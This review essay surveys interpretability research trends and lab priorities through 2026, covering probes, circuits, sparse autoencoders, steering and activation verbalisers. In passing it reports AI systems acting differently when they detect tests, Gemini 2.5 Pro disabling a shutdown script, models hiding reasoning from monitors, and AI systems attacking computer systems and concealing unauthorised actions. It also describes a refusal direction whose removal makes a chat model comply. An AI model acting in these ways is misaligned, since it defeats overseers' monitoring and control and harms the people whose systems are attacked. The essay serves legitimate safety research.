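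*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a "crisis of confidence" in the early probing studies. A powerful enough probe can learn grammar from its own training labels, whether or not the model encodes it. Researchers tried to rule this out with control tasks, in which they give the probe arbitrary labels and check that it can't learn those equally well. But even a sound probe can't show that the model uses the information. Showing that takes an intervention such as activation patching. Kendiukhov describes a move from asking whether a property is encoded, to asking whether a component causes a behaviour, to asking what algorithm connects input and output. The questions became popular in that order, but researchers kept asking the earlier ones.

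Work on circuits began in computer vision. In 2017, Chris Olah and colleagues published studies in the online journal *Distill* that visualised what individual neurons respond to. In 2020, they used the image classifier InceptionV1 to argue that such features connect into circuits. In that model, neurons that detect curves feed into neurons that detect more complex shapes. The same year, Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in the language model GPT-2 using causal mediation analysis, from which activation patching developed.

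Work on circuits in transformers followed in 2021, when Anthropic researchers developed a mathematical framework using toy models. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. They examined 34 models, and Kendiukhov reports that every model with more than one layer abruptly got better at using its context after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, just as the induction heads formed. Later that year Wang and colleagues described the circuit a small version of GPT-2 uses to pick the right name to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

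Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list 11 milestones in mechanistic interpretability from 2020 to 2023, of which five are about finding circuits and one is about probes. That probably reflects what excited people at the time, but a short, hand-picked list can't show how many researchers kept working on probes.

### The record of the language-processing conferences

A much larger count comes from outside the mechanistic literature. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) builds a citation graph of 185,384 publications. It contains every paper from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP), plus the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them. ACL and EMNLP sort papers into tracks, and since 2020 one track has been for "interpretability and analysis". For papers from elsewhere, Mosbach and colleagues trained a classifier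 to predict the track from the title and abstract. It wasn't very good at telling all the tracks apart, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false matches) of 0.61 out of 1. It was better at separating interpretability from other tracks, with 78 and 88 percent accuracy on two further sets of labelled papers.

The interpretability track grew 78 percent, from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than any other track that existed throughout that period. Mosbach and colleagues define interpretability broadly, as any attempt at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work inside, so a paper that only tests a model's answers can qualify. The track therefore included at most 160 mechanistic papers in 2023.

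They also wanted to know whether anybody else uses this research. Raw citation totals are misleading here because a few famous papers collect most of the citations, so they used the citation success index:

$$\text{CSI}(A,B) = P(\text{a random paper from } A \text{ has more citations than one from } B)$$

For 2023, a random interpretability paper had a 57 percent chance of being cited more than a random machine translation paper. Only the ethics and large language model tracks did better that year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the track, but this was also true of other tracks, so it does not set interpretability apart. A more informative measure is how often a paper lies on the shortest path between two others in the citation graph. Interpretability had the second-highest median on this measure, behind large language models.

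Between March and June 2024, Mosbach and colleagues asked 138 people in NLP which papers had influenced their own work. Of these people, 61 percent did not work on interpretability. Respondents named 29 papers more than once. Over a third of the 29 analysed representations, 24 percent involved probing, and nearly a quarter proposed new interpretability methods, a group that includes causal interventions, steering and the analysis of neurons. So four years after the first circuits papers, probing was still at least as influential in this community as all those newer methods together, although only seven of the 29 papers involved it.

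The mix was somewhat different among the 50 most-cited interpretability papers, where 40 percent were mainly analyses, 32 percent contributed evaluations, and 26 percent proposed new methods. Mosbach and colleagues also read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers from other tracks that relied heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third proposed a new method, for example for reducing bias. But this influence doesn't seem to extend to the biggest results, since 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability didn't rely heavily on any interpretability paper.

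The survey answers are consistent with this. Sixty percent of the respondents who worked on other topics said interpretability had given them research ideas, and 65 percent said it had changed how they think about what models can do. Seventy-two percent of all respondents called interpretability very important for work on bias and 63 percent for work on reasoning, whereas 31 percent thought it unimportant for engineering large language models. Most thought that NLP would have progressed more slowly without it, but not that progress would have been impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its impact lower than outsiders did, perhaps because they know the average paper as well as the famous ones. When asked what was missing, a quarter of those who answered mentioned unified, big-picture understanding, and a tenth mentioned agreed methods.

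The selection of respondents and papers affects all of these results. PhD students made up 41 percent of the respondents, and just one respondent was an industry practitioner who didn't do research. The initial set of papers leaves out machine-learning conferences such as ICML and NeurIPS, the website where Anthropic publishes its circuit work, and BlackboxNLP, a workshop devoted to interpretability. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 lists only 28 full papers, so that last omission probably matters less. Overall, the sample leans towards the older tradition of probing and representation analysis, and it is too early to show the effect of the method that dominated the next two years.

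### Sparse features

Sparse autoencoders build on sparse coding, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s and Trifonov and colleagues applied to sentence embeddings in 2018. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka date the first milestone for language models to 2022, when researchers recovered known features from a small transformer. The method became popular in late 2023, when Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* and a paper by Cunningham and colleagues appeared within weeks of each other. By mid-2024, Anthropic had extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

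The best count of what followed is in a critical survey from October 2026. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and the ACL Anthology for work on SAEs, dictionary learning, feature circuits and steering, mostly from 2024 onwards. They stopped on 12 October 2026 with 199 records. Merging duplicates left 194, and checking their scope and sources left 138 studies, which break down as follows:

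| Main topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 12 October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature methodology | 0 | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Dictionary design | 1 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Circuits and reasoning | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety and alignment | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Speech and multimodal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Linguistic structure | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Text analysis | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
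| **Total** | **1** | **18** | **53** | **66** |

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the table is "not a publication-growth curve". It covers only the studies that passed their screening, and they dated each one by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint that reached a conference in 2025 counts under 2025. The table still suggests that research has moved from building SAEs to using them, as dictionary design fell from 28 percent of the studies in 2024 to 23 percent in 2025 and 15 percent in 2026. It also suggests that nearly all the growth since 2025 has come from work on speech and on models that handle images as well as text. Without that row, the total rises only from 52 in 2025 to 55 in 2026, with eleven weeks of 2026 still to come.

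Overall, they conclude that the usefulness of SAEs depends on the task and the baseline, and that anyone who already knows what to predict should start with an ordinary supervised probe.

### Steering, monitoring and plain-English explanations

Many researchers were already working without SAEs. In 2023, Zou and colleagues popularised steering models along directions that represent high-level concepts such as honesty. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a harmful request, and that removing it makes the model comply.

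The size of this wave is visible in the survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, who gathered more than 200 papers that use interpretability to improve models and tagged each with the part of the model it works on. Thirty-five of the papers are about safety and reliability, nearly all of them from 2024 and 2025. Counting the tags for those 35 gives:

- 19 that work directly with the residual stream
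- seven that use SAE features
- five that use neurons
- three that use attention
- one that uses token embeddings

Twenty of the 35 papers steer the model by adding or subtracting a vector. Only one uses circuit discovery to find its target, even though Zhang and colleagues list "Circuit" among their search terms.

The survey selected papers that improve models, so it was bound to include many on steering, and its count of 20 out of 35 doesn't show steering's share of the field. The split between the residual stream and SAE features is better evidence. Both can be used for steering, and "Sparse Autoencoder" was another of the search terms, so the search was, if anything, biased towards SAEs. Even so, far fewer papers used SAE features than the residual stream.

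Probes are a less clear case. Five of the same 35 papers use probing to decide where to intervene, and Arb Research listed 11 works each under concept monitoring and lie detection in its review of 2025. These are moderate numbers. Probing was still influential among NLP researchers in 2024, so calling this a revival would be misleading. The main change is that researchers once used probes to look for parse trees and now use them to look for deception.

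The newest methods explain activations in natural language. Patchscopes, from 2024, copies an activation into a separate prompt designed to make the model describe it. LatentQA, an early activation verbaliser from late the same year, fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations. This work is hard to quantify, but we can compare how much space it gets in surveys. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues spend about four pages on Patchscopes and LatentQA, five on probes, five on finding and verifying circuits, and three on steering, with more on steering in a later chapter on safety. Feature extraction gets 22 pages, most of them on SAEs and their relatives. Rai and colleagues, whose review first appeared in 2024, had no separate heading for natural-language explanations in their chapter on techniques. They gave five pages to interventions such as patching, two to SAEs,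 and one to probing and visualisation together, under "Others". Page counts partly reflect how much explanation a method needs, and SAEs need a lot. Still, the new heading suggests that natural-language explanation had become a small subject of its own by 2026.

### Three workshops

Workshops reflect current research better than surveys do, because people submit work to them within months of finishing it. Mechanistic interpretability has had three workshops at major machine-learning conferences, at ICML in 2024, NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML in 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, who organised the third, report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that more than 600 people attended the second. They built their programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches, which suggests that enough researchers disagreed about this by 2026 to justify a workshop on it.

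Submission counts are not comparable from one workshop to the next because the rules changed. The ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop did not accept papers already accepted by a peer-reviewed conference or journal. The 2026 call for papers, in the workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, welcomes papers already accepted by the main ICML conference and papers under review at NeurIPS. Adding the workshop's papers to the conference's would therefore count some of them twice. The scope has also been loose from the start. The announcement of the first workshop, *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024*, invited work that wasn't "traditional" mechanistic interpretability, and the second workshop's *Reminder* (2025) advertised an "Expanded Scope" that included any work that helps people understand models.

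The conferences also grew fast. ICML received 9,653 submissions in 2024, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview*, and 23,918 in 2026, according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026). Submissions to the workshop would have had to grow about two and a half times over those two years for mechanistic interpretability just to keep its share of machine learning.

### Where keyword counts go wrong

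In spring 2025, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a large index of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" and found three papers for 2022, nine for 2023 and 23 for 2024. The counts grew quickly but are too small to be a good measure of the field. In 2023, the interpretability track at two NLP conferences had 160 papers.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give two reasons, exclusion and broadness. Exclusion means a search misses relevant papers, either because their authors don't use the phrase or because the work appeared on a blog or forum that the database doesn't cover. Broadness means it finds irrelevant ones. In PubMed, an index of medical research, most of the results were about mechanisms in medicine, including a study of brain tumours that combined machine learning with a mechanistic model of the disease. Results also depend heavily on small changes in wording.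 With "machine learning" added to both searches, a search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned 23 papers for 2024, while one for "mechanistic interpretation" returned five.

Searching for individual methods has the same problem, because their names change. Activation patching is also called interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis. Work on sparse features may be called dictionary learning or sparse coding, and Zhang and colleagues use "vector arithmetic" for what most others call steering. If researchers switch from one name to another, a search for the new name will show rapid growth even if the amount of work stays the same. Some titles contain none of the usual terms. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* is a spotlight paper at ICML 2026, which places it in the top 2.2 percent of submissions, according to Heidelberg University's news page. SVD is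 a standard way of breaking a matrix into simpler parts. A title search for "mechanistic", "circuit", "probe" or "sparse autoencoder" would miss the paper.

Counts also depend on how a survey labels papers that use several methods. Zhang and colleagues gave each paper only its primary tags, so their count can miss one of the methods in a paper that trains a probe to choose which SAE features to steer. Lamsiyah and colleagues let studies have several labels. Linguistic structure is the main topic of eight of their 138 studies, but 15 have something to do with it. Either number is defensible, but a count of main topics in one survey is not comparable with a count of all related studies in another.

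A survey's selection criteria affect any publication count based on its references. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe theirs in unusual detail in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. They list circuit analysis, SAEs, transcoders and steering vectors as eligible methods, but not probes, which the introduction presents as a step towards mechanistic interpretability. They also gave priority to work from 2025 and 2026. A count of methods based on their references would show few probes and a sudden rise in publications in recent years, partly because of these criteria.

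Because of publication lag, the same paper can be counted under different years. Zhang and colleagues list a study of safety-related SAE features by Weng and colleagues as a 2025 preprint, while Lamsiyah and colleagues list it under 2026, when it appeared in the proceedings of ACL. Wang and colleagues' paper on a circuit in GPT-2 was a preprint in 2022 and a conference paper in 2023. A one-year difference matters more for SAEs, which went from novelty to widespread doubt in about 18 months, than for a method that lasts a decade.

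### The dispute over "mechanistic"

Even with a perfect search, publication counts would depend on how "mechanistic" is defined. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic only if it makes a causal claim. In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's internals counts. The narrow cultural sense refers to a particular community, and the broad cultural sense covers all of interpretability.

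Whether Hewitt and Manning's structural probe counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on the definition. It meets both broad definitions but neither narrow one, because it makes no causal claim and its authors came from NLP rather than from the circle around Olah. The same is true of much of BERTology. The field's history therefore starts with circuits in about 2020 under a narrow definition, or with probes several years earlier under a broad one. Rai and colleagues explicitly adopt the broad technical definition. Barez and colleagues say that work on neural networks from as early as 1986 can count as part of the field's history.

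Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to a split between two communities. NLP researchers had studied the internals of language models for years before the mechanistic community, which had developed around vision models and published largely on blogs and forums, turned to transformers. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, many in NLP complained that the newcomers were rediscovering existing methods. The newcomers replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight. The two sides have since drawn closer, and Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that the traditional NLP community now embraces the word "mechanistic". This makes papers harder to count, because when a linguist who has trained probes since 2017 starts to call the work mechanistic, a keyword search will record a new paper in mechanistic interpretability even though the research hasn't changed.

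### More papers, a smaller share

Between 2024 and October 2026, the yearly number of studies in the Lamsiyah survey rose from 18 to 66, a factor of 3.7, while submissions to ICML rose by a factor of 2.5. SAE papers have therefore probably become a larger share of machine learning research, though not necessarily of interpretability research.

Take the survey's figures of 53 studies for 2025 and 66 for 2026 so far. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a matching search for all interpretability papers found 350 in 2025 and 600 in 2026. The number of SAE papers would have risen by a quarter, but their share would have fallen from 15 to 11 percent. In general,

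$$\frac{\text{new share}}{\text{old share}} = \frac{1 + g_{\text{SAE}}}{1 + g_{\text{all}}}$$

where the $g$ terms are growth rates, so the share falls whenever SAE papers grow more slowly than interpretability papers overall.

Suppose companies wrote 13 of the 53 SAE papers and only three of the 66. University output would have risen from 40 to 63, and the total would have risen even though companies had cut their output by about three-quarters. This is plausible because students can keep writing papers using a company's published SAEs long after the team that made them has moved on, as Google DeepMind's team partly did in 2025. Negative results can also raise the count for a while, since a paper showing that SAEs do worse than a simple probe is still counted as an SAE paper.

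## What the main laboratories say they work on

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lower priority. Such announcements show a change of direction well before paper counts do, and they usually include the reasons for it.

### Google DeepMind

Nine months later, the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now chooses problems that it thinks someone must solve before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) arrives, and uses whatever method works.

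Their year with SAEs explains much of the change. They had hoped that an SAE could turn any activation into a readable list of features, which would make almost everything else in interpretability easier. Through the first half of 2024 the team made the reconstructions more accurate and the lists shorter, but nobody could say how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared, Neel Nanda said he hadn't learned much in those six months. The team learned more once it tried SAEs on practical tasks. SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but probes and steering vectors generally worked better when the researcher already knew which concept to look for.

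Nanda and colleagues concluded that SAEs weren't useful enough to justify how much work the whole field was putting into them, though they did not call SAEs useless.

To avoid repeating the mistake, the team now ties each project to a "North Star" and a "proxy task". The North Star is the real goal, which usually concerns future models and so can't be tested yet. The proxy task is an objective test on a current model, chosen so that success would convince you that you had moved closer to the goal. Their main example is work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored zero for misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. Lindsey's team measured the difference in activations between contrasting prompts, one implying a test and the other a real user. When they subtracted that difference while the model ran,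 the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent.

Here the North Star is to stop future models from acting differently when someone is testing them, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in Sonnet. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy has a weakness, because the subtracted vector might carry concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case the steering would have caused the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. They doubt that this happened. They were impressed that a vector from a single pair of prompts had worked while SAEs, after years of effort, had not done better.

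Google DeepMind's interpretability team chooses among important problems by asking what interpretability researchers can do better than other people in AI safety. These strengths include editing activations, working out why a model did something odd, and testing explanations carefully when no answer key exists. None of this work has to involve complete understanding, and some of it doesn't involve the model's internals. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, the team began by reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused by conflicting instructions to finish its maths problems and to allow the shutdown. The researchers rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and they ended the investigation when the model complied every time.

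This makes the team hard to count. Nanda and colleagues sort research into a two-by-two grid by whether the method uses a model's internals and whether the purpose is understanding. The team used to work only on using internals for understanding. Its new scope covers three of the four cells and leaves out only ordinary machine learning. By contrast, *principles for picking practical interpretability projects* limits interpretability to techniques that rely on a person understanding the model's internal computation. That definition excludes reading a model's written reasoning and training a probe to use as a black-box classifier. It also excludes the shutdown investigation, although an interpretability team did it.

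The team changed direction in 2025 partly because models had become more interesting to study. They schemed, noticed tests and cheated on tasks, so researchers could study behaviour that had been hypothetical a few years before. Researchers had also become better at building model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that investigators can check their answers. Complete reverse engineering remained difficult because SAEs still left large errors and networks often compensate when a researcher disables a component, which makes causal experiments harder to interpret. Newer models also work through long chains of reasoning and tool use, with some randomness at every step. The team wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and especially within the next two to five.

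### Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team was the best-known group pursuing the ambitious programme. For most of its history, it mainly aimed to break models into interpretable components and describe how those components produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the previous year. The team now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

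One reason is that the easiest way to supervise a model, reading what it writes while it reasons, is becoming less reliable. This works as long as the model writes down the important reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, someone will have to inspect the activations directly. The trend also changes the pragmatic case somewhat. DeepMind's researchers recommended reading a model's reasoning first because it took little effort and worked surprisingly well, but a year later Anthropic was preparing for a time when this method might no longer work well.

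Anthropic has also investigated real misbehaviour. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide unauthorised actions. To find out why, researchers ask what the model was "thinking" at the time and which details of the situation led to its decision. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability and says the team has recently put a lot of effort into answering them, including in an investigation of an incident during cybersecurity testing by the UK AI Security Institute. The work includes explaining the causes to the public, which researchers tracing circuits in small models rarely had to consider.

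The remaining reason, Lindsey writes, is that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to anticipate how its training will shape the alignment of future models. A developer who can't predict how broadly a model will generalize from its training has to wait until the model is finished to see how it behaves.

The new agenda keeps some long-term basic science on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction. This presumably includes the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026. The technique can read out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers without fully decomposing the network. The team hasn't renounced decomposition either. Lindsey describes it as historically the "primary focus", so it may continue as a smaller one.

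Anthropic's horizon of 6 to 18 months and DeepMind's of ten years measure different things. Anthropic's is the time until a result helps people doing safety work, and DeepMind's is the time until the research has produced its full benefit. A better monitor could meet both deadlines. A ten-year study that produced something useful along the way could also suit DeepMind, but it would be a worse fit for Anthropic if the first useful result took three years.

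The new direction at Anthropic had a precedent in Lindsey's own team, which Nanda and colleagues described in late 2025 as five people who would take a puzzling behaviour and try features, probes and steering until they understood it, leaving objective tests mostly to the end. Nanda and colleagues thought this worked unusually well for that team because it had excellent judgement and early access to new models and private training data, and they didn't expect the same to apply to most of their readers. A year later Lindsey was writing on behalf of the whole interpretability team, so a minority approach inside Anthropic may have become the main one.

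### OpenAI

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply published on 5 December 2025, four days after DeepMind's post. He argued that researchers were making progress towards circuits that are simpler and more faithful to what the model does. In his view, understanding the mechanism matters most when several explanations fit the same behaviour, and this understanding has the best chance of carrying over to future models.

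Most methods analyze a finished model, but Gao and colleagues trained small transformers to be easier to understand from the start. Nearly all the weights in these models are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others, and the circuits for simple tasks are small enough for a person to follow. However, these sparse models need much more computing power than ordinary models to reach the same ability. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge some progress on models designed to be interpretable, but they see no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most capable systems. If they are right, sparse models will be useful mainly for what they teach researchers about ordinary ones.

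OpenAI's leaders became interested in interpretability for a more immediate reason. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. During that time, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up whose backers include Anthropic, about a possible acquisition or partnership.

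A price of more than $5 billion would be at least 125 times what Open Philanthropy expected to spend on its entire 2025 call for safety research. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because a buyer pays for a company's future products and profits as well as its research. Still, talks at that price show how much a large developer thought it might be worth to understand its own models after something had gone wrong.

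The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. His interest is slightly surprising because OpenAI had breaches to explain, which is as practical a problem as any on DeepMind's list, while Cammarata's research is among the most ambitious in interpretability.

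### Goodfire

Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Goodfire have developed parameter decomposition as part of the company's long-term research. They start with the network's weights because even a quite good SAE dictionary of activations can leave open how the network computes them. Researchers using either method assume that they must take the network apart in some new way before they can interpret it.

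In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata disputes the assumption that researchers must train a second model, such as an SAE, to untangle the first. He recommends studying a model's own neurons and the connections between them, which is how the circuits work of 2020 began. Researchers moved away from neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous, in an image classifier, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition offered an explanation and seemed to make a second model necessary. Cammarata, who worked with Chris Olah on the circuit that introduced the idea, was once convinced too, but he now thinks they misread the circuit.

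Cammarata attributes the apparent tangle in that classifier largely to weak tools and to architectural problems that later designs fixed. With better tools, he and his colleagues at Goodfire found one main function for most of the neurons they examined in large open language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the more formal account. Cammarata calls his essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis, but if it is right, the consequences for how researchers use their time would be large. If neurons are readable as they stand, the field put years of work into untangling something that was mostly untangled already, and AI agents could now run many experiments directly on neurons.

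In the forum reply *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) writes that nobody knows whether the techniques work on the leading laboratories' models, whose architectures aren't public. The reply also recalls that people wanted to reverse-engineer transformers partly to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. Anticipating such behaviour is a harder test than describing what neurons do on familiar text.

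Goodfire also does work that would fit easily into DeepMind's agenda. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's open training data and tools to predict how training would change a language model, trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples, and test repairs that kept the general gains from training. This work is data attribution in the earlier list of subproblems. One fairly small company has therefore been working on weights, neurons and training data at once, and someone who read only the essay on neurons would get the wrong idea of its research.

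### University groups

Universities seldom issue a single statement of priorities because each professor runs a separate research programme. David Bau's group at Northeastern University is known for finding where models store facts and for helping to build the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared computing service for academics. Much of the group's effort supports other researchers' projects. Atticus Geiger's best-known work, which began at Stanford, is on causal abstraction.

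Outside the companies, the reasons given for interpretability research can be very different. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a page on Stanford's website, answers the complaint that the field has contributed little to the great advances in AI. It points to Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 used a new method for explaining an image classifier's decisions to find a better classifier. Later, the discovery of induction heads led to better versions of the state space model, an alternative to the transformer, and causal abstraction improved steering. These examples are real, but the page was written to defend the field, and the citation study by Mosbach and colleagues found that most of the top papers outside interpretability didn't draw heavily on any paper within it.

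Better models and better scientific tools count as success here, which affects how effort is distributed. A student who improves a state space model succeeds by this standard without doing anything in particular for AGI safety. The companies' terms, "pragmatist" and "idealist", don't easily fit such a student.

Nanda and colleagues say their advice also applies outside the companies. Some of it suits universities better, because prompting, probing and steering need little computing power. But Nanda and colleagues prefer to study recent, capable models, and they hold projects on toy models or very small language models to a higher standard because the findings may be quirks of those models. Many students only have the resources to study toy or small models in detail.

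### The argument between pragmatic and ambitious research

The main argument for the pragmatic approach is that it gives researchers feedback. Without feedback, they can spend months on an elegant explanation that turns out to be wrong, or improve a metric unrelated to anything they care about. The SAE work of early 2024 is a painful example because good researchers did it in good faith. DeepMind's team now tries to get early evidence that an idea is promising within two weeks. Researchers can still start from curiosity, but by the end of the two weeks they should have an objective test of the insight, preferably one that makes sense to somebody who doesn't believe in features or circuits.

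Short timelines add to the case, because a complete theory of neural networks in fifteen years would come too late if AGI arrived within five. Nanda and colleagues say they would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, since long projects are made of shorter steps. They also think that partial understanding has been enough for most successes so far. They picture networks as having some clear structure that explains the main features of behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. If so, the first part of the work yields much more than the rest.

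Critics answered that great discoveries don't happen this way. One commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before working them out, and considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. The commenter also worried that a generation of safety researchers had given up on fundamental science without knowing what they were giving up.

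The comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because a fair estimate of the value of curiosity would have to include the open-ended projects that failed and were forgotten. Another participant replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. A third pointed out that curiosity about intelligence had contributed a good deal to the dangers that safety researchers now worry about.

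Nanda and colleagues partly agree with the objection. They think undirected science may produce the biggest breakthroughs and want part of the field to continue with it, though they disagree among themselves about how much of it to support. Their claim is about what the next researcher should work on. They expect curiosity-driven work to attract more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it. But they admit they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering in particular is overcrowded, which leaves a large gap in their argument.

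The deeper disagreement is about which methods will still work on future models. Subtracting a vector exposed Sonnet's behaviour under testing, but nobody fully understands why it worked, so nobody can predict whether it will work on a model that represents tests differently. This worry extends well beyond interpretability. *Returning to ARC* puts the chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives at 20–30 percent. Such a breakdown would be most dangerous if the old tests kept giving reassuring results. Ambitious researchers hope that understanding the mechanism would reveal the failure, or at least show which assumption no longer held.

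DeepMind's researchers know that a proxy can fail like this. Their example is a lie detector that responds only when a model openly admits in its reasoning that it should lie, which could score perfectly on a bad benchmark but miss a model that lies more cleverly. Their remedy is to regularly look for flaws in their own tests and replace the ones that no longer track the goal. They add that the objection also applies to detailed maps of today's circuits, which won't transfer if future AI is very different from today's language models. They think the topics most likely to last are those that have stayed relevant across architectures, and the one they name is superposition. Ten months later, Cammarata's essay argued that the classic evidence for superposition was an error.

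Another complaint is that judging research by practical results neglects understanding. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* calls the new approach "quietly broken" and objects to a hybrid in which researchers keep the tools of interpretability but judge success by a chosen downstream metric. If only the metric matters, fine-tuning beats an explanation whenever it scores higher, and the explanation gets no credit for being true. Nanda and colleagues reply that a task can test understanding itself. In one study, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and challenged colleagues who didn't know the goal to discover it. A simpler test is to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user, then make the change and check the result.

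That reply works for understanding that can be tested soon, but not for a theory whose first testable prediction is five years away. If a company abandons such long-term research, nobody else may be able to finish it, even if many academics want to. In other sciences, academics take over work that companies drop, but here most of them lack the best models, the training data for those models and the computing power to experiment on them. Bau's shared service narrows the gap for open models, but it can't show whether a theory holds for Claude or Gemini.

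Advocates of the pragmatic approach reply that no one has proposed abandoning ambitious reverse engineering. DeepMind's researchers describe it as one of several approaches worth trying and say they would welcome a complicated method from it that demonstrably worked. Gao's work on sparse models and Goodfire's work on neurons also show that some companies still funded ambitious research after DeepMind had moved away from it. But advice about what the next researcher should work on becomes outdated as people follow it. In late 2025, Nanda and colleagues believed that most of the field was not yet taking a pragmatic approach. Anthropic's team has since moved in that direction, so that advice should be reassessed against who still works on ambitious reverse engineering.

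There is still little evidence on whether detailed explanations developed on one generation of models hold for the next, and both camps could learn from such tests. If these explanations carry over more reliably than simple steering vectors and probes do, the extra years of work will be much easier to justify. Otherwise, the argument that only deep understanding generalises will be much weaker.

### People and practice behind the statements

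Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic said how many staff changed projects, so "shifted substantially" could mean that three in ten people did or that nine in ten did. The only headcount in either statement is the five people on Lindsey's team in 2025. Outside estimates don't show the size of the change either. Arb Research's estimate of 30–60 full-time equivalents for pragmatic interpretability covers the year that ended just before DeepMind called for more of it.

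On 22 December 2025, three weeks after the pragmatic manifesto, the DeepMind team announced Gemma Scope 2, a large new collection of SAEs and transcoders for Google's open models. The release is fairly consistent with the post, because training such a collection takes months, so much of the work must have come earlier, and Nanda and colleagues had said that they still valued SAEs for exploring a model without a hypothesis. Still, the release alone would suggest that SAEs remained a priority, whereas anyone who had read only the March announcement would have expected the team to be finished with them at that scale.

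Anthropic's practice seems to have changed well before the statement did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) described a new activation verbaliser that Anthropic had already used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Anthropic also continued to pursue older interests. The May edition of *Circuits Updates* (2026), its series of informal research notes, reported on which features will steer a model's behaviour, and the June notes included a new variety of SAE. The only item in the October notes was an improved version of the Jacobian lens.

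The SAE project and the improved lens both came from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which is for outside researchers, although Lindsey co-authored the lens work. They are therefore weak evidence of how the permanent staff divided their time. The results in the notes are meant to be treated like something a colleague might share for a few minutes at a lab meeting.

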